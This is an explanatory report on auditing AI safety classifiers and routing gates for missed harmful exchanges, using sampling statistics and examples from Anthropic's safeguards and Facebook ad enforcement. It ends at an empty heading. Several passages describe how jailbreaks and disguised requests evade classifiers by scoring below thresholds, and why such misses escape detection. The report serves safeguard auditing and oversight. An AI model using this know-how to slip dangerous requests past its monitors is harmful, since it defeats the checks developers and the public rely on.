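# How outsiders can audit classifier-based AI safeguards for misses and evasion

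## What do safety classifiers and routers do, and what counts as a miss?

A safety classifier is an automated check on the requests people send to an AI model, or on the model's answers. It scores each one for how likely it is to belong to a use the developer wants to prevent, such as work on a biological weapon or an attack on a computer network. If the score is high enough, the exchange stops. The classifier and the rule for acting on its score together make up a classifier gate. The classifier is usually a machine-learning model too, much smaller than the one it guards. Developers add it because training a large model to decline dangerous requests does not work reliably enough. People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting that get past a model's safeguards. In tests that the AI company Anthropic reports in *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, jailbreaks worked 86%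 of the time on an unguarded model and 4.4% of the time on a model guarded by the company's first classifiers.

Some gates send a suspicious request to a less capable model, called the fallback model, instead of refusing it. Anthropic built Claude Fable 5 around this approach, which is known as capability-based routing. The company released Fable 5 in June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions, which is open only to a small group of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, when Fable 5's classifiers fire in the company's own apps, a model from its older Opus line answers and the user sees a notice. Programmers who use Fable 5 through the Messages API, the interface for software, get a block and a coded reason instead, unless they have opted in to the fallback.

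Every gate makes two kinds of mistake. A false alarm, or false positive, is a harmless exchange that the gate blocks or reroutes. A miss, or false negative, is an exchange that the gate should catch under the developer's own policy but lets through. A user whose homework question is sent to a weaker model may well complain about the false alarm. Misses usually go unreported, because the user who got the dangerous answer has no reason to mention it and the gate recorded the exchange as ordinary. Outsiders, meaning anyone who tests a safeguard without working for its developer, therefore come across false alarms all the time but have to look for misses.

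### From request to verdict

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) introduced a design that checks both the user's question and the model's answer. If a student asks how vaccine makers grow a virus, an input classifier reads the question first. If the question passes, the model starts to answer, and an output classifier scores the answer token by token (a token is a word or part of one), so it can stop the model mid-sentence. If neither classifier blocks it, the student gets the whole answer. The classifiers are called "constitutional" because Anthropic writes a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to stop, and generates training examples from it.

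In that design, each classifier checked only half of the conversation, but an answer that seems harmless by itself can be dangerous when read with the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the preceding conversation. This more than halved the number of successful attacks in tests with human attackers. It also used 50% more computing power, which is a lot for a check that has to run on every conversation.

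The researchers reduced the computation needed by splitting the work between two stages. A lightweight screen checks all traffic, and a more compute-intensive classifier checks only what the screen flags. The screen in their final system is a linear probe. As a language model produces each token, it computes a long list of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a weight learned in training and adds up the results to get a score for that token. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. For one mid-sized model, Cunningham and colleagues put the probe at about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The system then averages the scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word does not stop a conversation.

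When the averaged score passes a set level, the system hands the exchange to the second stage, a version of the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 that Anthropic trained for the purpose. The verdict rests on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with the external classifier works better than using either alone, probably because they make mistakes on different exchanges. Their rankings of jailbreak attempts were less similar than the rankings from two external classifiers.

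Anthropic ran this system on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026 as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system scores real exchanges without acting on them. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the full system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

The first stage can flag exchanges liberally, because a false alarm uses only a little extra computing time. But if the probe gives a dangerous exchange a low score, the better classifier never receives it. The second stage can therefore correct the first stage's false alarms but not its misses, and the probe was the only check on about 945,000 of those million queries. Developers also design the first stage to detect different things. OpenAI has used a fast topical filter that determines whether a conversation concerns biology at all, whereas Anthropic trained its probe to detect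 jailbreak attempts. An auditor needs different test cases to find misses in a topical filter than to find misses in the probe.

### Thresholds, and what a refusal rate leaves out

The score at which a gate acts is its threshold. Take an invented day with a million exchanges, of which 100 belong to the class that the policy is meant to catch. The base rate, the share of all traffic that the gate should catch, is then 0.01%. The same classifier might produce these counts at three different thresholds:

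| Threshold | Harmful, caught | Harmful, missed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 4,905 | 994,995 |
| Middle | 80 | 20 | 420 | 999,480 |
| High | 50 | 50 | 50 | 999,850 |

Recall, the share of what the gate should catch that it does catch, falls from 95% in the top row to 50% in the bottom row. Moving from the low threshold to the middle one cuts blocks from 5,000 to 500, which users would immediately notice and welcome. It also raises misses from 5 to 20, which no user would notice.

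The gate in the middle row blocks 500 of a million exchanges, or 0.05%, the same rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured. But a gate that caught only 10 of the 100 harmful exchanges and blocked 490 harmless ones would also have a rate of 0.05%. A refusal rate counts every blocked exchange, harmful or harmless, but leaves out the harmful ones that the gate missed. It is a fair measure of how much a gate annoys people, but on its own it is close to useless as a measure of protection.

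Anthropic describes the 0.05% figure as a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as the proportion of all production queries that the system refused. If some of the refused queries were real attempts at misuse, the rate of false alarms was lower than 0.05%. Anthropic also calls the result an 87% drop, measured from the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported for the original system. The newer paper gives the previous generation a production refusal rate of 0.073%, which would make the drop about a third.

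Cunningham and colleagues did measure misses, but on different data. For several of their comparisons, they tuned each classifier to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Then they counted how many of about 7,000 exchanges written by hired attackers got through. This is a sensible way to rank classifiers, because it compares their misses at the same refusal rate on ordinary conversations. It does not measure recall on everyday traffic, because people paid to break a system do not write like its ordinary users.

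### The safety margin, and the biology update of August 2026

Anthropic set Fable 5's thresholds low on purpose. The company explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it blocks a band of requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls the safety margin. A wider margin means more blocked users and fewer misses. It also means that someone who gets slightly past the gate reaches material that is still probably harmless. Requests in the margin are hard to count as errors, because blocking one is an intended false alarm and letting one through hardly matters as a miss.

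Anthropic's *More details on Fable 5's cyber safeguards and our jailbreak framework* sorts cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk dual uses such as developing exploits, low-risk dual uses such as scanning public systems, and benign uses such as debugging. (Dual uses can help both attackers and defenders.) The gate should stop prohibited and high-risk requests. It should let many low-risk requests through, but it still stops a large fraction of them, and these make up most of the margin.

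Anthropic has moved this line in both directions within a few weeks. In late June, after a reported bypass led to the model's suspension, it retrained the cyber classifier. It said the new version blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding and debugging more often. The biology update in August moved the line in the opposite direction.

At launch, Fable 5 blocked almost all questions about biology. On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, consulted internal and external experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own testing, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Questions about lab results, symptoms and coursework should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions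 about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the fallback model, which by then was Claude Opus 5.

The announcement doesn't give a miss rate. Anthropic writes only that it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and for dual-use research. "Generally" could mean a recall of 99% or 80%.

A reader can infer something about the missing number from the 85% in only one situation. Suppose there were 1,000 biology fallbacks before the update and 150 after it, on the same traffic. If the gate should have caught more than 150 of the original 1,000 requests, some of those must now be getting through. If it should have caught only 20, the remaining 150 might include all 20 or none of them, and the reduction would be 85% either way. Anthropic's assurance makes "none" hard to believe, but it doesn't narrow the range much further.

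It is also unclear what produced the 85%. Moving a gate's threshold moves it to another row of the same table, where fewer false alarms mean more misses. A better classifier gets a new table and may have fewer of both. Anthropic says its classifier has improved at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, but its diagram also shows the boundary moving through the safety margin. The company also rewrote the rules. Because the policy determines what counts as a miss, recall before and after the update would measure shares of different things, even if the company published both figures.

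Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that some users of the next release, Fable 5.1, could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes this as 60% fewer false positives, partly because the model is now allowed to look for software vulnerabilities. The classifier need not have become more accurate to produce that part of the drop, since Anthropic had decided to stop blocking those requests. Axios also repeated the 85% figure for biology, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes its biology safeguards as the same as Fable 5's, so this is probably the August gain again.

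### Four failures that look alike from outside

A dangerous answer may reach a user because the written policy is flawed, the classifier makes a mistake, someone tricks the classifier, or the system fails to respond properly after the classifier flags the exchange. These failures look the same to the user but need very different fixes.

A policy gap occurs when the gate follows its rules but the rules leave something out. For instance, Anthropic's cyber classifiers do not cover fraud and scams that involve no malware, although the company says that separate classifiers block some of the topics the cyber classifiers omit. If such a request passes, retraining the cyber classifier on the existing rules would not block it. Some rules also depend on what other models can do. The policy covers finding vulnerabilities "that are not easily found by other widely available models", so a request can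 fall out of scope because a competitor has released a better model.

An ordinary miss is a request that the policy clearly covers, asked in plain words, which the classifier scores too low. A miss through evasion is one where the user deliberately shaped the exchange to score low. Anthropic draws the same distinction when it writes that classifiers sometimes fail to notice dangerous content and that users can sometimes trick them. Ordinary misses can, in principle, be measured as a share of the traffic that the classifier should catch. Evasion has no stable rate because it depends on who is trying and for how long, and one person who finds a universal jailbreak, which works across a whole class of harmful requests, can share it with everyone else.

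In the remaining case, the classifier flags correctly but the system fails to act on the flag, or acts too late. The reroute may not happen, or an alert may sit in a queue that nobody reads. Lateness is the subtler problem. In Anthropic's own tests, reported in June, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs on ExploitBench, a benchmark that asks a model to build working attacks on known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. That is a recall above 99% when counted by run, but the flag came after 27 turns on average. Little was lost if the early turns were spent reading code, but if they already contained something an attacker could use, the flag came too late to withhold it. Cunningham and colleagues faced the same problem with their 7,000 attack exchanges. They counted an attack as stopped if the classifier fired at any point while the model was writing, and they noted that this may understate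 the attackers' success.

Some classifiers are designed to flag jailbreaks only after the model has answered. In a document on its safeguards, Anthropic describes more powerful classifiers that run offline to identify jailbreaks and attempts at them. These may well catch what the live safeguard missed, but they can't block an answer the user has already received.

What outsiders can see depends on their access. An ordinary account holder with expertise can find gaps in the published policy without special permission. They also see every false alarm on their own requests. If they get an answer that the policy should have stopped, they know something failed, but they cannot tell whether the classifier scored the exchange too low or flagged it to no effect. They also cannot estimate from a single case how often such failures happen.

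Benchmarking firms have so far mostly measured how often a safeguard triggers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says that Artificial Analysis recorded Fable 5 falling back on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index, mostly on science questions, and that Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. These firms could also measure ordinary misses if they had a set of questions that the policy clearly covers. Most benchmark questions were not written for that purpose, so a near-total refusal rate on them is more a sign of a wide safety margin than of high recall.

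Hired attackers and researchers who report bypasses through Anthropic's HackerOne bug-bounty programme see little besides evasion, because that is what they are asked to find. Government testers with early access to models and their safeguards can test for both ordinary misses and evasion, using cases they choose. Anthropic has promised this access to designated government partners, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested Fable 5's cyber safeguards before and after the June retraining. To find flags that the system failed to act on, testers would also need the classifier's verdict alongside each answer, which early access does not by itself include.

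None of these outsiders sees the live traffic, so they rely on what the developer chooses to publish about it. In Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), for example, the company's own investigators describe misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Developers also miss some failures. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed one that fits none of the four descriptions. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers against biological weapons had been switched off for those chats over eleven months. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a security blogger's reading of the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An outsider could have tested the public version of the gate daily throughout that period without detecting the failure.

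## How can misses be counted when almost all traffic is harmless?

A developer's logs show which exchanges its gate flagged, but not which of the others it should have flagged. Even a developer with complete logs therefore has to estimate recall. Take an invented month with 10 million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 9,920 | 10,000 |
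| Passed | 20 | 9,989,980 | 9,990,000 |

Recall is 80 / (80 + 20), or 80%. Suppose reviewers read all 10,000 flagged exchanges and make no mistakes. They find the 80 harmful ones and can calculate precision, the share of flags that were right, which is 0.8%. They learn nothing about the 20 harmful exchanges the gate missed. If the gate had missed 2,000 instead, recall would be below 4%, but reviewers would see the same flagged exchanges.

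Plain accuracy, the share of all exchanges that the gate treats correctly, doesn't help either. It is 99.9% here, and it would rise to 99.999% if the developer switched the gate off. For this reason, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) argue in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" should mean precision and recall where EU law requires platforms to report it for automated moderation.

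### Why flagged cases overstate recall

Medical researchers have the same problem, because doctors rarely order a biopsy for someone whose screening test was normal. They call the resulting error verification bias. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, a study that gives the definitive test only to people who screened positive will overestimate sensitivity, which is the medical term for recall. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies from major medical journals.

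*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives the example of a hypothetical screening programme with 500 patients. The scan is abnormal for 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. The scan is normal for the other 400, and only 40 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five. Among patients with a biopsy, the scan found 50 of 55 cancers, so its sensitivity seems to be 91%. But the 40 biopsies represent 400 people with normal scans, so the five cancers represent about 50. In the same way, the 50 cancers in the abnormal group represent about 67. The corrected sensitivity is 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%.

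This correction is fragile when few misses are known. The corrected sensitivity would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one, so a single patient in 500 changes the estimate by ten points. Cronin and Vickers also recalculated a published study of a cervical cancer test, which had reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% after finding no false negatives. One false negative would have lowered it to 70%.

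The correction also assumes that only the test result influenced who got checked, which is rarely true of an AI gate. A developer mostly hears about misses from bug-bounty reports, journalists and its own investigations. If it hears about two misses, it can divide 80 by 82 and announce a recall of 98%. But it can't scale up those two as the doctors scaled up their five, because they aren't a random sample and nobody knows how many unreported misses each one represents.

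### What a clean random sample rules out

The straightforward way to count misses is to read a random sample of the exchanges that passed. In the worked example, 20 of the 9,990,000 exchanges that passed are misses, so a sample of 10,000 would contain about 0.02 misses on average, and about 98 of every 100 such samples would contain none.

A clean sample does set a limit on how common misses can be. Suppose a share *p* of the passed exchanges are misses. One random exchange is harmless with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* of them are all harmless with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which a clean sample would be only 5% likely:

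(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

The last step works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained the reasoning to doctors in a 1983 article called *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?*

If reviewers read a random sample of 10,000 unflagged exchanges and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that at most 3 in 10,000 unflagged exchanges are misses. Across 9,990,000 unflagged exchanges, that allows about 2,997 misses. If the classifier caught 80 harmful exchanges, its recall could be as low as 80 / (80 + 2,997), or 2.6%.

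A bigger sample helps, but slowly. To show that recall is at least 50%, the reviewers have to rule out more than 80 misses, which takes a sample of about 375,000 exchanges with no misses in it. At a minute per exchange, that is more than 6,000 hours of reading. A sample that size would contain 0.75 of the 20 real misses on average, so the reviewers would have a slightly better than even chance of finding at least one, which would raise the upper limit on misses above 80.

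Random sampling works much better where harm is common. Some social media platforms publish its prevalence, meaning the share of posts that break the rules, and Wei and colleagues point out that recall follows from it:

recall = violations removed / (total posts × prevalence)

If 2 in 1,000 posts are violations, a sample of 10,000 contains about 20, which is enough for a rough estimate. In the worked example, the base rate is only 1 in 100,000.

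### The elusion test

Lawyers use the same kind of sample. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to hand over every relevant document from a collection, and software picks out the likely ones. An elusion test checks a random sample of the documents the software rejected to estimate elusion, the share of all rejected documents that are relevant. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) notes that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points, and that this led to an "odd fixation" on the number 2,399. In the worked example, a margin of two percentage points would be 199,800 exchanges of the passed traffic.

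Some legal teams use a simpler rule called accept on zero, under which the review passes if the sample contains no relevant documents. With a sample of 2,399 exchanges, the gate in the worked example would pass this test 99.5% of the time. If the developer switched the gate off and let all 100 harmful exchanges through, the system would still pass 97.6% of the time, so at this base rate passing is almost no evidence that the gate works.

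When a sample fails, legal teams often use it to retrain their document-review software and then test again. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) points out that this makes the final result too optimistic, because testing is more likely to stop on a sample that passes by luck. If a poor classifier has a 10% chance of passing one test, it has a 41% chance of passing at least one of five. An auditor who receives a clean sample from a developer should therefore ask how many samples were tested before it.

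Elusion also doesn't measure recall, which is the share of all harmful exchanges that the gate caught. With 20 misses, recall is 80% if the gate caught 80 harmful exchanges and 20% if it caught five. To estimate recall, reviewers need to sample both the exchanges the gate caught and those it let through, and *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how to sample each. Even then, the estimate is biased because it is a ratio of two uncertain numbers.

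*The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) complains that vendors have "grossly exaggerated" how accurately sampling can measure recall. It also objects to testing only the review software and not the keyword search that threw out documents beforehand. An auditor of a two-stage gate could easily repeat that mistake by sampling only exchanges that reached the second classifier, which leaves out everything the first-stage screen cleared.

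### Sampling by classifier score

If the developer has stored the classifier's scores, reviewers can find more misses with the same effort by reading more of the exchanges that scored just under the threshold. Banks call a similar practice below-the-line testing. Suppose the top-scoring 0.5% of passed exchanges, 49,950 in all, contain 15 of the 20 misses. A random sample of 10,000 of these would contain about three misses on average, compared with 0.02 in a sample of the same size from all passed traffic.

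The reviewers then have to correct for having read some layers more thoroughly than others. For each layer, they divide the number of exchanges in it by the number they read and multiply by the misses they found. The estimate is the sum over all layers:

estimated misses = Σ (*N* / *n*) × *m*

Here *N* is the size of a layer, *n* is the number of exchanges read in it and *m* is the number of misses among them. Three misses in the top layer give 49,950 / 10,000 × 3, or about 15.

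Wei and colleagues found in simulations that this approach estimates recall efficiently, and then used it on part of Reddit. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) measured the gain on a classifier with a recall of 0.95 that finds paragraphs about wages in notes from conversations with businesses. Over 1,000 repetitions, the spread of the recall estimates was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with sampling by score.

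Misses in the low-scoring layer are harder to estimate. In the worked example, this layer has 9,940,050 exchanges and five misses. If reviewers also read 10,000 of these exchanges, each one represents 994, and the sample has about a 1 in 200 chance of containing a miss. If it contains none and the top layer yields its expected three misses, the audit estimates 15 misses in total and a recall of 84%. If it contains one, that miss adds 994 to the total and the estimated recall falls to 7%. Nobody runs the audit enough times for the estimates to average out to the correct total of 20 misses.

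At 95% confidence, the top layer could contain up to about 39 misses, given the three found there. The remainder could contain up to 2,982, even though its sample had none. The low-scoring exchanges therefore account for almost 99% of the misses that the audit can't rule out, and the guaranteed recall is still only about 2.6%.

The assumption that low-scoring exchanges contain few misses may be reasonable for ordinary misses, but it is less safe for evasion. The central bank's classifier rarely gave a low score to a paragraph about wages, but a business describing its wage costs has no reason to disguise the subject, while someone evading a gate does. If the disguise works well enough, a dangerous request gets a score typical of harmless traffic. Other successful evasions may score higher, because an attacker who sees only whether a request passed may stop at the first success, which could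 be just under the threshold. Sampling by score would find some of those exchanges, but it would have very little chance of finding the well-disguised ones.

### Counting with a second detector

Auditors can look for low-scoring misses by running a different detector over the same traffic. Ecologists count fish with a similar method, called capture-recapture. They catch some, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in the next catch have marks, the first catch was about half the population.

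For a gate, let *a* be the number of harmful exchanges it caught, *b* the number a second detector found, and *c* the number that both found. The estimated total is:

total = *a* × *b* / *c*

Suppose the gate caught 80 exchanges and the second detector found 50, including 40 that the gate also caught. The gate therefore caught 80% of what the second detector found, and the estimated total is 80 × 50 / 40 = 100. Together the detectors found 90 different exchanges, so both missed about ten. The estimate is unstable when the overlap is small. If the second detector had found only five exchanges and the gate had caught four of them, the estimated total would still be 100, but with an overlap of three it would be 133.

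The formula assumes that the two detectors are independent: the second detector is just as likely to find a harmful exchange the gate missed as one the gate caught. If the gate finds a share *p* of the harmful exchanges, the second detector finds a share *q*, and both find a share *r*, the formula gives roughly the true total × *pq* / *r*. If the detectors are independent, *r* equals *pq* and the estimate is right. If they tend to find the same exchanges, *r* is larger than *pq* and the estimate is too low.

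The error can be large. Imagine that 80 of the 100 harmful exchanges are in plain words and 20 are disguised. The gate catches all 80 plain ones, and the second detector finds 50 of those and none of the disguised ones. The overlap is 50, the estimated total is 80 × 50 / 50 = 80, and the gate seems to have a recall of 100%. (If the detectors specialise in different kinds of request, the error goes the other way, and recall looks worse than it is.)

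Two classifiers trained on the same rules and examples will probably share many blind spots. A probe and an external classifier are a better pair because their rankings of jailbreak attempts differ more, but they still aren't independent. Investigators who follow suspicious accounts may be a better second detector, because they use information that isn't in the text of a single exchange.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes a medical statistics method for combining several screening tests without assuming they are independent. It uses the patients who had a definitive test to estimate how many of the others have the disease, taking all their screening results into account. For a gate, this would mean reading a sample of the exchanges that neither detector flagged. Perhaps ten of those millions of exchanges would be misses, so the auditor would again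 depend on random sampling.

### Reviewer error

These calculations assume that reviewers are always right. If reviewers wrongly called one harmless exchange in 1,000 harmful, which would be a very low error rate for a subject like dual-use biology, a random sample of 10,000 passed exchanges would produce about ten apparent misses, almost certainly all false. Scaled up to the whole traffic, that gives an estimate of 9,990 misses and a recall of 0.8%.

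Sampling by score reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The top-layer sample would contain three real misses and about ten false ones, which would give an estimate of 65 misses and a recall of 55%. The opposite mistake does less damage here, since a reviewer who overlooks one of the three real misses would raise the estimated recall from 84% to 89%.

A second panel can remove most of the false misses by rereading only 13 exchanges, but it won't find harmful exchanges that the first reviewers overlooked. To measure how often reviewers overlook them, an auditor can mix known harmful exchanges into the sample without telling the reviewers which they are.

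Reviewers who apply the policy correctly may also disagree about what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) predicts incidents by multiplying a model's failure rate by the expected number of queries, and shows how much the result depends on how failure is defined. The open model GPT-OSS gave incoherent answers 6.1% of the time. Gemma, another open model, gave almost none but failed to refuse more often, at 14.1%. Counting incoherent answers as failures raises GPT-OSS's failure rate but hardly changes Gemma's. For a gate with a wide safety margin, auditors would have to agree in advance whether a probably harmless request that gets through is a miss.

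### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Several research groups have tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Their methods mostly measure how often a model gives a bad answer, rather than how often a classifier misses one, but the same statistics apply to both.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the fact that a model's answers vary. The same query may get a refusal 9,999 times and a harmful answer once. They call the chance of a harmful answer the query's elicitation probability. If *n* queries have probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is:

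1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ)

A million queries with a probability of one in a million each give a 63% chance.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, so Jones and colleagues forecast those probabilities. They convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the ten highest scores from a small test against the logarithm of how rare such a score is. The points lie close to a straight line, and extending the line predicts the worst query in a much larger set. In tests on queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, forecasts for 90,000 queries based on a sample of 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time.

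For a gate, a factor of ten could be the difference between 20 misses and 200. Most of the experiments also used the probability of one harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful answers in general. More importantly, the method assumes that future queries come from the same population as the test queries. Jones and colleagues say that real adversaries may adapt, but they did not model this, so the forecasts account for repeated queries better than for evasion.

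Estimating a very small probability of eliciting a harmful answer takes thousands of answers with plain random sampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs 10 to 20 times fewer. It alters a copy of the model to make the copy give harmful answers more often, collects those answers, and weights each one by how likely the original model was to write it compared with the copy. With 500 answers, the method can estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000. Sampling by score uses the same principle, since reviewers look where misses are common and then correct for having looked there.

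Their results also show that small tests can miss harmful responses. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its single most likely answer, 1.6% of 313 harmful queries got a harmful response. After 10,000 random answers to each query, 74% had received at least one. Innocent rewording could also make a harmful response more likely. For one query about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most harmful of 25 paraphrases raised the probability of a harmful response from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%.

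That method needs the model's weights, which outsiders don't have for most leading models. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) only requires sending prompts and reading the answers. It breaks a rare event into more common steps, such as finding the longest 10% of answers, then the longest 10% of those. Four such steps, each with a probability of 1 in 10, reach an event with a probability of 1 in 10,000. This worked with as few as 200 evaluations, including on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Eshra and colleagues measured overlong and repetitive answers, where it is easy to see a model getting gradually worse. A safeguard that only passes or blocks gives an outsider no such intermediate steps. The prompts also came from an artificial distribution, and Eshra and colleagues say the results don't estimate how often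 something happens in real use.

These estimators can fail at the very low rates auditors most want to measure. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tested several on small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. Methods that search for a triggering input often found none and estimated the rate as exactly zero. Another method tended to overestimate, which they consider reasonable when auditing for catastrophic risks.

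The closest work to a count on real traffic is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). Williams and colleagues take the beginnings of real conversations, have an unreleased model write the next reply, and grade the results automatically. They calculate that about 700,000 conversations would let them detect any new type of misbehaviour that occurs in more than 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000. This standard is stricter than the rule of three because it requires ten occurrences and allows for up to ten new types. Harmful exchanges are rarer than this in the worked example, where 700,000 exchanges would contain about seven, one or two of which would be misses. Williams and colleagues say that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

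### Which methods need the developer's logs

| Method | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Random sample or elusion test | Logs of passed exchanges |
| Sampling by score | Logs and the stored classifier scores |
| Capture-recapture | Logs, with a second detector run over the same traffic |
| Forecast from elicitation probabilities | No logs, but many answers per query and test queries that resemble real ones |
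| Importance sampling with an altered model | No logs, but the model's weights |
| Simulated deployment | Recent conversations from the logs, or public ones as a weaker substitute |
| Seeded test | No logs, only access to the gate |

Public conversations can substitute fairly well for a developer's own data when measuring common failures. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, and their predictions of real misbehaviour rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's own recent data. But WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and at the base rate in the worked example, a public collection of that size would contain only one harmful exchange.

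A seeded test avoids the base-rate problem because the auditor writes the harmful requests. If an auditor submits 300 requests that the policy clearly covers and the gate catches all of them, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1% on the miss rate for such requests. This is a much stronger result than finding no misses in 10,000 passed exchanges, and it requires no logs. But the bound applies only to requests like those 300. To estimate recall on live traffic, the auditor would need to know how real users phrase dangerous requests, and most of the evidence on that is in the logs.

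## How have outsiders measured misses in content moderation?

Anyone with an account can see much of what a social network's moderation system lets through. Outsiders can therefore count misses on real traffic without the company's logs, by collecting posts, deciding which break the rules and checking which stay up. Where they can't see the traffic, they submit test cases and watch what happens to them.

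### Undeclared political ads on Facebook

Facebook requires advertisers to declare ads about politics, elections and social issues and to show who paid for them. If an advertiser doesn't declare such an ad, Facebook is supposed to catch it, either in a review before the ad runs or in a later check. In *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement*, Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues (2022) measured how well the later check worked between July 2020 and February 2021.

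The researchers took their data from the Ad Library, Facebook's public archive. It keeps political ads for seven years but removes all other ads as soon as they stop running. It treats political ads that Facebook missed as ordinary ads, so those disappear too. The researchers therefore copied the active ads of every page in the study about once a day, then checked each ad again after 14 days to see whether Facebook had flagged it. They collected 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

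There were too many ads for anyone to read and decide which were political, so the researchers relied on a rule in Facebook's policy that politicians, parties and campaigns must declare all their ads, whatever the ads are about. This meant they only had to identify the political advertisers, which they did from electoral registers, curated lists and the categories that pages choose for themselves, such as "Politician". They counted any undeclared ad from one of these pages as a miss if Facebook hadn't flagged it within 14 days, and found 116,963 misses.

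To measure false alarms, the researchers had to read ads. Facebook flagged 72,678 undeclared ads within 14 days, and three of the researchers labelled a random sample of 300 flagged ads from the US. They judged 166 to be non-political and 65 political, and couldn't agree on the other 69. Scaling the sample up to all flagged ads gives an estimated 40,191 wrongly flagged and 32,487 rightly flagged. The second figure favours Facebook because it counts every disputed ad as political; counting only the clearly political ones would give about 15,700. Cybersecurity for Democracy's *Samples of ads misclassified by Facebook* includes one clear mistake, an ad from a Ford dealer in Las Vegas inviting people to look at its new models.

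Le Pochat and colleagues put Facebook's recall at 22% (32,487 / (32,487 + 116,963)). But the 32,487 catches come from all advertisers, and the 116,963 misses come only from political advertisers. Among political advertisers, Facebook caught 6,010 of 122,973 undeclared ads, or 4.9%.

The audit also gives a false negative rate of 4.5%, which is the share of *all* ads from political advertisers that went undeclared and unflagged. This figure looks much better because these advertisers declared most of their ads themselves. By this measure, Facebook did best in the US, at 0.96%, and far worse in countries such as Argentina and Malaysia, where the rate was at least 30%. The US rate was low because American political advertisers mostly declared their ads. Of the 11,356 ads they left undeclared, Facebook caught only 416, or 3.7%, which is slightly worse than its worldwide result.

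None of these figures covers the review before an ad runs, because rejected ads never reach the Ad Library. Facebook says it rejected about 3.3 million ad submissions aimed at the US in the months before the 2020 election. If a tenth of those were undeclared political ads, adding them to the catches would raise recall from 22% to about 76%. This is a rough illustration, since the months and countries don't match. The audit's count of misses is much more reliable than its estimate of recall, because all 116,963 ads got past both checks.

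Even that count is probably too low. The researchers found pages through Facebook's reports, which list a page only after at least one of its ads has been declared or flagged as political, so the data omits advertisers that never declared an ad and were never caught. It also omits undeclared ads about social issues from charities and companies, which someone would have had to judge one at a time.

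### Test ads that never ran

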